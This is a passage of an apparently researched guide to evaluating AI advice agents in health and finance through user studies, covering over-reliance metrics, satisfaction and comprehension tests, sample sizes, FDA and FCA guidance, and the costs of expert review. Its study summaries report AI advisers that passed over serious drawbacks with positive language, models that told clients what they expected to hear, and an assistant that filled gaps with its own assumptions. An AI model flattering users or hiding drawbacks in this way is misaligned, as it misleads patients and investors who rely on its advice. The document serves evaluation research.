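Suppose an agent advises nurses whether each of 100 patients needs to see a doctor today. An expert panel has already determined the right answers, and the agent is right in 80 cases. The nurses follow its advice in 72 of those 80 cases (90%) and in 14 of the 20 where it is wrong (70%).

Rejecting good advice is called under-reliance and accepting bad advice is called over-reliance. These nurses have a little of one and a lot of the other. The gap between the two rates shows how well they tell good advice from bad:

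P(follow | agent right) − P(follow | agent wrong) = 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20

Nurses who followed everything would have a gap of zero, and so would nurses who tossed a coin. Here is how the group compares with nurses who accept all the advice and with an invented second group that is better at spotting errors:

| | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | All advice followed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
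| These nurses | 72 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 86 | 78 |
| Second group | 80 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 86 | 94 |
| Nurses who accept everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100 | 80 |

Because each decision is a yes or a no, rejecting bad advice gives the right answer. The first group makes 72 + 6 = 78 right decisions, two fewer than if it had accepted everything, since it rejected eight pieces of good advice and only six pieces of bad advice.

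A trust questionnaire could easily miss all this. Both real groups follow the agent 86 times, and both might score 5.4 on the Jian scale, since its statements concern the agent in general rather than particular cases. The first group might even estimate correctly that the agent is right about 80% of the time, yet still be unable to tell which 20 cases to question. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured this kind of discrimination and concluded that trust and confidence ratings don't necessarily reveal it.

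The totals also hide what the nurses would have done alone. In 20 of the 22 studies, participants made their own decision first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. Suppose the nurses do the same, with these results:

| Nurse's first answer | Agent's advice | Cases | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | All stay right |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 switch to the right answer |
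| Right | Wrong | 12 | 6 switch to the wrong answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | All stay wrong |

The nurses were right in 72 cases on their own. The agent's advice helped them correct 12 mistakes but led them to make 6 new ones, bringing the total to 78. In the other 8 of the 14 cases of over-reliance, the nurse had already made the same mistake, so the agent failed to help but didn't mislead anyone. A clinic would fix the 6 cases by making doubtful advice easier to spot, while the other 8 suggest that the nurses need training or a more accurate agent.

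Making nurses answer before they see the advice forces them to think about each case. They may not do this on a busy ward where the advice is already on the screen, so the study may understate over-reliance. Showing some nurses the advice from the start would test for this.

The 70% is also a rough estimate because it comes from only 20 cases. If those cases were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%. Decisions by the same nurse aren't independent, so 100 decisions from five nurses give a less precise estimate than 100 from 50 nurses. Researchers can include more wrong advice than the agent normally gives, but users may then notice and become more suspicious than they would be at work. The errors should also be ones the agent has made, since absurd ones are too easy to catch.

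### Scoring satisfaction

The System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke devised in 1986, has ten statements that people rate from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable. The score is:

SUS = 2.5 × [sum of (rating − 1) for odd items + sum of (5 − rating) for even items]

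On the ten-item System Usability Scale, a patient who answers 4 on every odd item and 2 on every even item earns 3 points per item, so the score is 2.5 × 30 = 75. Scores run from 0 to 100 but aren't percentages. The average across many products is about 68, so a clinic system that scores 65 is slightly below average, not a comfortable pass.

SUS dates from long before chatbots, and none of its items covers whether the system understood what someone typed. The 16-item Chatbot Usability Questionnaire covers this, as well as how the chatbot handles errors. Like SUS, it is scored from 0 to 100, and its benchmark is 68. Lauer, Pfeiffer and Mehdiyev (2026) used it alongside a trust scale in *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot*. Their five experts gave a tool for drawing business processes 67.2 for usability but only 48.8% for trust. An evaluator who used only one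 of the questionnaires would have missed this difference.

The Net Promoter Score (NPS) comes from a single question: how likely are you, from 0 to 10, to recommend this service to a friend or colleague? People who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, and those who answer 0 to 6 are detractors.

NPS = % promoters − % detractors

A net promoter score of +30 can come from 50 promoters and 20 detractors among 100 patients, or from 30 promoters and no detractors. It therefore makes sense to publish the full distribution of answers, which shows how many unhappy patients a clinic has to call. With 100 patients split the first way, the margin of error is about 15 points in either direction, so a rise from +30 to +38 could easily be chance. The question also fits a renewal service awkwardly, since few people recommend their clinic's refill system to friends.

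Observation can reveal dissatisfaction that a survey misses. People who give up halfway rarely fill in a form at the end, so the evaluator should count them and, if possible, call a few. Repeat use is weaker evidence of satisfaction, because patients may have no other way to renew a prescription. Liking an adviser also doesn't mean that its advice has any effect, as the title of one experiment indicates: *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour* (2026).

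A satisfaction survey, such as the one Utah plans for its renewal pilot, also needs at least one question that patients answer after they have used what the agent gave them. The woman with the stronger tablets would probably give the agent the highest rating on the day it renewed her prescription, but a lower one a week later if the double dose had made her faint.

### Testing whether the message was clear

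Asking people "How easy was this message to understand?" is a quick way to measure clarity, but it doesn't detect misunderstandings they haven't noticed. The woman who misunderstood "Keep taking it as usual" would answer "very easy", because the words are easy to read.

Health workers use a method called teach-back, in which patients explain instructions in their own words. For the renewal, a researcher might say, "Tell me how you'll take these tomorrow morning." Repeating the message isn't enough, since the woman could recite "as usual" and still take two tablets. The researcher could also hand her the new bottle, filled with sweets instead of tablets, and ask her to put tomorrow's dose in a cup.

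The researchers should list the correct answers on the scoring sheet before the study starts. In this example there might be three: the patient should take one tablet, each tablet is twice as strong as the old ones, and she should not take the old ones as well. Two people can score the recordings independently, without knowing which version of the message each patient read.

In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the FDA recommends open-ended, neutral questions for testing what device users know. A question like "You know it's only one tablet now, don't you?" would give away the answer. The same method works in finance. The retiree might rate the fund document as perfectly clear, but a better test is to ask how much he would have if he sold the day after buying. If he says $120,000, he has missed the $3,600 entry charge.

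*Consumer understanding* (2026), a review by the UK financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes a British firm that tests new messages on vulnerable customers and rewrites them until people recall at least 80% of the key points. This target is easy to track, but it treats all points alike. Patients could average 80% even if a third of them got the dose wrong, provided everyone remembered the pharmacy's opening hours. When misunderstanding a point could be dangerous, it is safer to report the share of people who got that point right.

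Another small firm in the review had customers read back key details with the policy documents in hand. This tests whether people can find the information, which is useful for a contract. Patients at home are unlikely to reread an agent's message, so a study should test them without it, preferably a day later.

Asking patients to rate the message's clarity is still worthwhile when a study also tests comprehension, because the two results together show who is at risk. Patients who misread a message they found clear have no reason to call the pharmacy, as a confused patient might.

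### Cases, participants and comparisons

Real cases are the best way to learn whether patients are satisfied and take the right dose, because the consequences are real. They are a poor way to study over-reliance, because researchers can't ethically leave dangerous advice in place to see whether a nurse catches it, as they can in a simulated case. A reasonable compromise is to replay cases the agent has handled, including its mistakes, with the patients' identities removed. The advice then comes from a working AI. About seven of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated one, which is a weakness.

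Paid participants from online panels are cheap and available within hours. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and nearly half the studies gave them tasks unrelated to their expertise. Panel members can show whether a sentence is ambiguous to most English speakers. But someone who has never taken lisinopril has no "usual" dose to confuse with the new one, so a panel could approve a message that misleads real patients. Like test clients with no money at stake, panel members may also accept advice too readily. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that over-reliance falls when people have more to gain from a right answer, so paying a bonus for correct decisions may help.

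A result is hard to interpret without a comparison group. If 82% of patients understand the agent's message, that is a poor result if 95% understand the pharmacist's, but a good one if only 60% do. Random assignment is the fairest way to form the groups, since patients who choose the agent are probably younger and more comfortable with technology. The comparison group should receive whatever patients would get without the agent, which may be a printed label and a two-day wait. In a study of advice, each nurse can instead judge some cases with the agent and others without it. Each nurse then serves as their own comparison, which usually reduces the number of nurses needed.

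A single session is enough to test a message, but trust changes with experience. A nurse may check everything in the first week and almost nothing by the sixth, or stop using the agent after one memorable mistake. Raees and Papangelis found that most studies measure reliance only at fixed points, and that its development over time has been little studied. A study lasting several weeks could give nurses the three-item trust scale every Friday and compare their answers with how often they overrode the agent that week. It should also report who dropped out and when, because an average of only those who stayed will overstate trust.

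Most of these studies need approval from an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the US. A clinic that surveys patients only to improve its own service may be exempt, but it should ask the committee to confirm this. If a study plants errors in the agent's advice, participants can't give fully informed consent without knowing about them, but a warning that some advice will be wrong makes participants more vigilant than usual. Committees often allow researchers to withhold such details if the risk is low and they explain everything afterwards. If a comprehension test uses a participant's real prescription, researchers should also correct any misunderstanding about the dose before the participant leaves.

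### How many people to recruit

To compare the averages of two groups, a common rule of thumb is:

people per group ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the standardised effect, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 15.7, rounded up. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d if it exists.

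If trust scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, an effect size of 0.3 is a difference of 0.36 points on the seven-point scale. Detecting it takes 16 / 0.3², or about 178 people per group. An effect size of 0.6 takes about 45 per group, because doubling the effect divides the number of people needed by four. If a fifth of participants are likely to drop out, the evaluator would need to recruit about 223 per group to end up with 178.

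McGrath and colleagues had about 45 people in each group. That was plenty because their stories made the AI clearly good or clearly bad, and the effects were 1.6 or more. A small change to an agent's wording will rarely have an effect that large. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had 309 participants on average, enough to detect an effect of about 0.3 between two groups. But sample sizes varied widely, and a study with four groups would need twice as many participants to detect the same effect.

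For percentages, such as the share of patients who know their dose, the rule becomes 16 × p × (1 − p) / (difference)², where p is the average of the two percentages. Detecting a difference between 80% and 90% takes about 204 people per group (16 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.01).

The FDA's 2016 guidance suggests a minimum of 15 people from each distinct group of users. This is much smaller than these figures because researchers in a usability test have a different aim. They watch people closely to discover what goes wrong and why, so that they can fix it. The FDA cites a 2003 study by Faulkner, who drew repeated samples from a group of 60 software users. Samples of five found 86% of the known problems on average but only 55% in the worst case. Samples of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%.

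Those results came from one piece of software, and rare problems are harder to find. If each patient has a 10% chance of misreading the dose, a test with 15 patients has a 79% chance of catching the mistake at least once. If each patient's chance is 1%, that falls to 14%. A test with no errors among 15 patients is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the true error rate could still be as high as 18%. It makes sense to run small tests until they reveal no new problems with the message, then run one large study to measure how many people still misunderstand it.

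### Where regulators ask for user testing

If an agent counts as a medical device in the US, the FDA recommends testing the final design with its intended users whenever a mistake in use could cause serious harm. The test should cover every task where such a mistake is possible, and taking the right number of tablets would surely be one. Conditions should be realistic, and the maker's own employees generally shouldn't take part. Participants shouldn't think aloud, because people don't do that in ordinary use. Researchers have to watch whether participants succeed instead of relying on their opinions, then interview them about what went wrong.

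The FDA issued a revised edition of its guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), in August. Its recommendations are still not binding. Research Collective and Emergo by UL, two consultancies that advise device makers, found in *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) that the revision mainly updates definitions and moves the advice on paperwork elsewhere, leaving the approach to testing essentially unchanged.

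That paperwork now has its own guidance, in use since August 1, 2026, which FDA staff explained at a town hall, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). Makers submit full test results only for the riskiest new designs and changes. In one example, a company that improves its algorithm for spotting gut lesions but leaves the screen unchanged submits only a short summary. That example may not apply to agents, because a new language model may word its messages differently even if the app looks the same, and the 2016 edition counted all the information a device gives its users as part of the interface. A model update that changes "take one tablet" to "take it as usual" would seem to call for a new test. FDA staff also stressed that the categories determine what a company submits, not how it should test.

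The FCA's *PRIN 2A.5 Consumer Duty*, last updated in June 2026, is binding on UK financial firms. They must test communications with customers before sending them "where appropriate", monitor their effect afterwards, and investigate and correct any problems they find. In deciding whether to test, firms should consider how important the customer's decision is, how many people will receive the message, how vulnerable they are, how much harm a misunderstanding could do and whether the message is too urgent to delay for testing. Most of these factors would favour testing the messages of an agent that recommends funds to thousands of retirees.

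Firms can test a standard letter before sending it, but an agent writes a new message for every customer. The closest equivalent is probably to test a varied sample of its messages before launch and keep sampling afterwards. Where appropriate, firms must also ask customers in one-to-one conversations whether they understand. The rule's examples are branch visits, phone calls and "other interactive dialogue", which seems to include a chat with an agent. But the retiree could answer "yes" without knowing about the entry charge, so asking him to explain the cost would give the firm more useful evidence.

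The FCA's 2026 review, which included a survey of 38 firms, found that several still treated sales figures or a lack of complaints as evidence that customers understood. The regulator doesn't consider either reliable. Its examples of good practice include short comprehension checks and asking customers to explain the main message in their own words, though firms don't have to adopt every example. Small firms can test on a small scale. One checked its letters about missed payments and its renewal webpage every two weeks with three to five recent customers, focusing on people who had little confidence online or spoke English as a second language.

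## What user studies have found that other measures missed

User studies take longer than benchmarks, so evaluators need a reason to expect different results from them. Several experiments have compared how well people did with an AI system, or how they rated it, to automated scores or expert judgments of its work, and the results often disagree. Most of these experiments tested chatbots, which can give advice but can't renew a prescription or place an order.

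### Correct advice that people couldn't use

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them to respond as if the symptoms were their own. Participants named the conditions they considered relevant and chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

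The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and ran a version in which a language model played the patient.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
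|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a model chose the right level of care about as often as people with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

The transcripts show that correct answers were lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of the conversations, partly because people left out details. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message left out necessary information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Even when a relevant condition came up, people often left it out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions people finally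 listed, 39% were correct, barely more than among the models' suggestions.

The models were partly at fault. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Two cheaper tests, medical exam questions and simulated patients, would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues scored the models on exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, but fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded on the matching scenario. Simulated patients succeeded more often overall than real people did. They also failed to show which scenarios would cause trouble, because their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to that of real people.

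The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, which favours long answers, and people listed only 1.3 conditions on average. But this wouldn't explain why people with a model did no better than people with a search engine.

### Liking an answer and judging its accuracy

Bean's participants often failed to benefit from good advice. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) looked at the opposite risk, that people accept bad advice. The journal NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

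The researchers collected 150 patient questions and the doctors' replies from a telemedicine site, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged the AI's answers. One patient had air trapped under the skin and asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix it. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the drain that treats it. The AI replied that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". It is the wrong operation for this condition, but the AI's answer sounds suitably cautious to anyone who doesn't know that.

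In one of the experiments, 96 members of the public each rated ten answers without knowing who or what had written them:

| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The low-accuracy AI answers scored at least as well as the doctors' answers on every measure, though the differences were small enough to be chance. People rated the accurate AI answers slightly above the inaccurate ones, so they may have had some sense of quality, but it was far too weak to protect them from the inaccurate ones.

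An answer was labeled "low accuracy" even if three of the four physicians marked its accuracy as "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so some answers got the label without any physician calling them wrong. At least three of the four also knew that they were grading an AI. When six other physicians graded the answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. Some of the "low accuracy" answers may therefore have been better than the label suggests. Participants were also only imagining themselves as the patient, and they couldn't ask a follow-up question.

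*Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on questions about a rare autoimmune disease that attacks the optic nerves and spinal cord. Three specialists scored six models' answers to 20 common questions without knowing which model had written each answer. Ten hospital patients then asked three of the models two questions of their own and rated how satisfied they were. Software also estimated the reading age needed to follow the answers the specialists had scored.

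| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen 3.5 Plus | DeepSeek 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended reading age (software) | 14.4 | 15.7 | 13.5 |
| Accuracy (specialists, 1–5) | 3.97 | 3.85 | 3.78 |
| Safety (specialists, 1–5) | 3.98 | 3.93 | 3.97 |
| Humanity (specialists, 1–5) | 3.43 | 4.50 | 3.95 |
| Satisfaction (patients, 1–5) | 3.55 | 4.40 | 3.75 |

DeepSeek did best in the software evaluation, Gemini got the specialists' top marks for accuracy and safety, and the patients clearly preferred Qwen. The patients ranked the models in the same order as the specialists did for humanity, meaning attention to the patient's feelings, dignity and individual needs. Qwen often wrote phrases such as "we understand your concerns". Its answers to the specialists' questions were also about twice as long as Gemini's, which may have made them seem more thorough.

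The study shows that a hospital couldn't have worked out the specialists' accuracy ranking from its patients' ratings, or the patients' favourite model from the accuracy scores. It doesn't show that the patients preferred a less accurate model, because the difference in accuracy between Gemini and Qwen wasn't statistically significant, and the specialists scored answers to different questions from the ones the patients asked. Clinicians also read every answer before a patient saw it, so nobody could have been satisfied with dangerous advice. The study had ten patients from one hospital, so the exact figures mean little.

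About half of the patients' questions were about how the disease would progress, compared with six of the 20 questions that the specialists had approved. An evaluator who used only the specialists' list would have given too little attention to the subject patients most wanted to discuss.

### Investors who couldn't tell good advisers from bad

The closest equivalent in finance is a laboratory experiment reported in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 64 people through a university and analysed data from 60. Each participant played an investor described in a short story, such as a cautious person who wants regular dividends. An AI adviser interviewed the participant about the investor's preferences, then discussed four stocks one at a time. The participant then ranked the stocks, and the researchers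 compared the ranking with one based on a financial expert's scores.

They measured the match with Spearman's correlation, which for four stocks without ties is:

ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 10

A perfect match scores 1, a reversed ranking scores −1, and random rankings average 0. Someone who swaps the best two stocks scores 0.8. Someone who puts the best stock last and keeps the other three in order scores 1 − (9 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 10 = −0.2.

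One group of participants compared an adviser that used the interview with one that ignored it. Another group compared an adviser with a conscientious personality to one with an extroverted personality, both of which used the interview. Participants rated each adviser from 1 to 7.

| Adviser | Match with the expert | Satisfaction | Emotional trust | Willingness to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the interview | 0.11 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
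| Used the interview | 0.31 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Conscientious | 0.26 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Extroverted | 0.12 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.5 |

Using the interview helped only when the adviser had correctly recorded more than half of the investor's preferences. In those cases the match rose to 0.48. Otherwise it fell to −0.23, about as bad as putting the best stock last. Interviews went wrong most often with the investor who liked risk. A human expert captured 89% of this investor's preferences, while the AI advisers averaged 53%. Some participants confused growth stocks with value stocks, and the model sometimes recorded preferences that nobody had expressed.

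Participants barely noticed the difference between the adviser that used the interview and the one that didn't. They rated the first significantly higher for providing the financial knowledge they needed, but not for trust, satisfaction or even understanding their needs.

The result for the two personalities is more worrying but less certain. People were significantly more willing to use the extroverted adviser, although their rankings were worse after talking to it. This adviser used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks. According to the paper's abstract, people were also more satisfied with it and trusted it more. But the difference in satisfaction could easily be chance, and the difference in emotional trust was significant only among people whose interviews with both advisers had gone well. With about 30 people in the comparison, the gap between 0.26 and 0.12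 could be chance too. So although the experiment is good evidence that people didn't recognise better advice, the evidence that they preferred worse advice is weak.

If investors aren't responding to the quality of advice, they may be responding to its style. *Trustworthy FinAInce*, from September 2026, varied the style while keeping the recommendation the same. GPT-5.3 Instant wrote advice for eight financial decisions, and the researchers rewrote each piece in two styles, one like a certified planner's and one like an online forum's. They showed these versions to 285 US adults.

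Readers found the planner's version clearer, better reasoned and more relevant than the AI's, by about a third of a standard deviation, and thought it less likely to mislead or harm. They also preferred the forum version to the AI's on these points, though they thought its author less knowledgeable. Labels that named the source had less effect than style. Style, labels and the type of decision together explained no more than 15% of the variation in trust, quality ratings and intended reliance. The rewriting may have slightly improved the advice itself, because independent readers noticed extra material in five of the eight sets. Still, an agent that only learns to write like a planner would probably get better ratings without giving better advice.

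Another experiment recorded people's decisions instead of their ratings. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. They then showed each person either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation, chosen at random, and let them change their choices. Both recommendations came from the same product information.

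About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations ended up in people's final portfolios. If one recommendation put 60% of the money in risky funds and the other put 20%, savers who saw the first would end up, on average, with about 15 percentage points more in risky funds than savers who saw the second. Four-fifths of participants changed their portfolios, and nearly all of them moved towards the advice they had received, typically about halfway. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference. The two recommendations led to no detectable difference in return for the amount of risk taken, so the choice between them mainly changed how much risk people carried.

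An expert reviewing the two portfolios might reasonably approve both, since a pension has no single correct allocation. Only an experiment with savers could show how much of the extra risk they would end up bearing.

### Professionals who could see the errors

The people in these studies mostly lacked the knowledge to check what they read. Lauer and colleagues instead recruited five experts who worked with diagrams of business processes in their jobs. The experts spent two weeks using an assistant that draws such diagrams from written descriptions.

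Participants found the assistant pleasant and easy to use, and thought it would outperform an inexperienced person. But when asked whether they could rely on it to be correct, they gave it an average of 1.8 out of 5, the lowest score on the trust questionnaire. In their comments, they explained that the assistant captured only part of a long description, and that a request to change one step could alter others. If a description was unclear, it filled the gaps with its own assumptions instead of asking.

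The experts learned to give the assistant long descriptions in pieces and then fit the results together. A benchmark that scores only the finished diagram would not measure this extra work, and could even credit it to the assistant. One expert said the tool slowed down work on complex processes.

The gap between the experts' usability and trust scores is hard to interpret because the two questionnaires have different benchmarks. Usability was just below its benchmark, while trust was about 11 points below the suggested minimum. The sample was also only five experts, all from the same organisation. They filled in the questionnaires after discussing the tool together for more than three hours, so they may have influenced one another.

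Even so, their low trust looks like good judgment, because they could point to the faults behind it. They also warned that beginners would need better diagrams than they did, because beginners can't easily spot mistakes. A company that tested the assistant only on beginners might therefore get higher trust scores.

### Why users can't replace the expert check

All these results depend on the user as well as the system. The models in Bean's experiment could name a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but that was of little use to people who didn't know which symptoms to mention or which suggestion to believe. Nurses using the same models might have done much better. A hospital that plans to give an agent to patients therefore learns little from a trial with nurses. A low score in a user study also doesn't by itself mean that the agent's advice was wrong.

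A high score doesn't mean the advice was right, either. Suppose the renewal agent orders the wrong medicine, a tablet that combines lisinopril with a diuretic, and clearly tells the woman to take one each morning. She would pass a comprehension test and give the service top marks, but the clear instructions would make her more likely to take the wrong drug. A pharmacist who compared the order with her prescription would see the error at once.

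The same thing can happen in finance when an agent tells clients what they expect to hear. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that language models based investment advice mainly on clients' stated risk tolerance and largely ignored circumstances such as age, income and when they would need the money. The retiree with $120,000 to invest would probably feel that such an agent had listened to him, until he needed the money for his house and found that the funds had fallen in value.

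It makes sense for experts to grade the same conversations that users took part in, as well as a separate set of test cases. Bean and colleagues did a simple version of this by searching each conversation for relevant conditions, which let them separate advice the agent never gave from advice that people didn't use. These two failures need different fixes. An agent that didn't get enough information should ask more questions, while one that gave the right answer among several wrong ones should say which is most likely and what to do about it.

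User satisfaction is most useful for choosing between agents that have already passed the expert check. If two agents are equally accurate and safe, a hospital has good reason to pick the one its patients prefer, because they are more likely to keep using it. Using satisfaction to decide whether an agent is accurate enough would favor agents that give warm, long and confident answers.

### Do the findings still hold for newer agents?

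Much of this evidence is old. Shekar's study used answers from GPT-3. The experiments by Bean, Takayanagi and Choi date from 2024, and Takayanagi's adviser ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model even then. Current models have far more medical and financial knowledge, and people have had more practice using AI. The tasks were also artificial, because participants usually pretended to be ill or to have someone else's savings.

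Better medical knowledge would solve only part of the problem that Bean found. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, so a perfect model could add only about five percentage points. Most of the loss in accuracy came during the conversation. But the models alone chose the right level of care in only 56.3% of cases, and a newer model could improve on that considerably. Newer models may also be better at asking questions, which would address the loss during conversation.

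The evidence on current health tools is mixed, and much of it comes from tests without human users. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. The format of the questions may have contributed to these errors. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that five leading models, tested on 17 scenarios, were 6.4 percentage points more accurate when the messages read like a patient's. In some cases, forcing the models to answer with one of four letters caused many of the errors. After a second experiment that followed the original method more closely, the researchers rejected the simple conclusion that natural conversation fixes the models'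 errors.

Artificial tasks can make an AI look worse or better than it is. Realistic wording only partly solves this problem if a researcher has already decided which symptoms the message will mention. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests with ready-made cases skip the stage at which patients work out how to describe what is wrong. It proposes testing that stage separately, for example by checking whether the model asks the key questions first and corrects a patient's unsafe plan.

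Li's patients used models from spring 2026, and their satisfaction still followed the models' manner more closely than their accuracy. *Trustworthy FinAInce*, which also used a recent model, found that style affected how people judged the same recommendation. Neither study tested whether people could act correctly on what they read, so they don't show whether Bean's main result would change with newer models. Researchers have also begun to test conversational AI with real patients, as in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), which took place in a primary care clinic.

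Unlike these chatbots, agents can look up a patient's record, which could remove one cause of missing information. The renewal agent can find spironolactone there even if the woman doesn't mention it, though the record won't contain a dizzy spell she had yesterday or a herbal remedy she bought online. Acting on her behalf also creates a new risk. Bean's participants ignored a lot of good advice but could also ignore bad advice, while a patient has less chance to reject a bad order that her agent has already sent.

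A 2024 failure rate may not apply to an agent built in 2026, but an agent with a better model may still have the same problem. Bean and colleagues published their scenarios and data, so a company that thinks its agent no longer has the problem can test this by repeating the experiment with members of the public.

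## What expert review costs

Repeating Bean's experiment takes money as well as volunteers, and asking experts to grade the same conversations takes more. Most of the cost of an expert audit comes from four numbers:

cost = cases × reviews per case × hours per review × hourly pay + fixed costs

The fixed costs include writing the rubric, recruiting and training reviewers, and setting up software to display the logs. An evaluator mostly pays these once, but may have to redo the reviewing whenever the company changes the model behind its agent.

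### Reviewing answers for health workers in Rwanda

*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) probably gives the most detailed public account of these costs. The study tested whether language models could advise Rwanda's community health workers, who provide basic care with limited training. The models gave a single answer to each question, so reviewing them was simpler than reviewing an agent.

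Over three weeks, 101 health workers in four districts recorded 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda about typical patients. Nurses rejected 1,534 recordings that were incomplete or inaudible or gave too little information, leaving 5,609. Local general practitioners (GPs) and senior nurses answered nearly all of these, and so did five language models.

The researchers then drew 524 questions at random for six senior doctors to score. The doctors worked in two groups, each with two raters and a supervisor. The raters independently scored six answers to each question, one from a clinician and five from the models, on 11 items such as missing information, possible harm and understanding of local conditions. If their scores on an item differed by more than one point out of five, they met to discuss it. The researchers dropped 18 questions that the raters couldn't settle.

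All five models scored higher than the clinicians. They were also far cheaper, but checking them was not:

| Work | Cost in US dollars |
|---|---|
| A nurse screens and sorts a question | 0.48 |
| A senior nurse answers it | 3.80 |
| A GP answers it | 5.43 |
| A model answers it in English | 0.0035 |
| A senior doctor carries out one assessment | 9.17 |

At these prices, an assessment cost about 2,600 times as much as a model's answer (9.17 / 0.0035). It also cost more than paying a GP to answer the question.

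The true ratio may be lower. The researchers paid $9.17 per "question–answer pair" and count 262 pairs for each group, which matches the number of questions, not answers. If the fee covered all six answers to a question, a doctor earned about $1.53 for each, or some 440 times the cost of the model's answer. But *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, treats $9.17 as the price of one response.

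Rutunda and colleagues also estimated the cost of checking such a service nationally. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. If each asks one question every working day, and a review costs a tenth of the study's fee, the daily bill is:

60,000 × $0.917 = $55,020

Over 240 working days, that comes to $13.2 million, which matches the paper's figure of over $13 million a year. At the full fee, the total would be $132 million. The researchers conclude that human review can't be sustained as the long-term safeguard for a service like this.

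The estimate leaves out follow-up questions, translation, training, software and correcting bad advice that reviewers find. It also covers only one assessment per question, although the study used two raters and a supervisor. On the other hand, it assumes that someone checks every answer. Checking one answer in ten at the full fee would cost the same $13 million, and a health ministry could decide to check far fewer.

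### Why agents take longer to review

A doctor can read a short medical answer in a minute or two, but an agent's log is much longer. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had people with software expertise mark every error in 148 logs from agents that searched the web or fixed software. The web-search logs averaged about 287,000 tokens (fragments of text that average about three-quarters of an English word). The software logs averaged about 617,000, and the longest log had 7.5 million.

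An average web-search log is therefore as long as a 215,000-word book. The annotators spent about 30 minutes on each log, so they can't have read every word. They worked through it step by step, and much of the text was probably formatting or repetition. Researchers then did four rounds of checking, which took 20 minutes each. The annotators didn't check facts against sources outside the log, which Deshpande and colleagues note would take longer. An auditor of the renewal agent would have to do so, because the agent may have used an out-of-date drug list.

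Long rubrics also take time to apply. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the work of junior investment bankers, such as building a financial model of a merger. The average rubric had 150 criteria, so a banker who spent 30 seconds on each would need 75 minutes per task. That excludes any time spent checking how the agent reached its result, and an agent could call its language model up to 539 times on one task.

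### Hours per case, and what an hour costs

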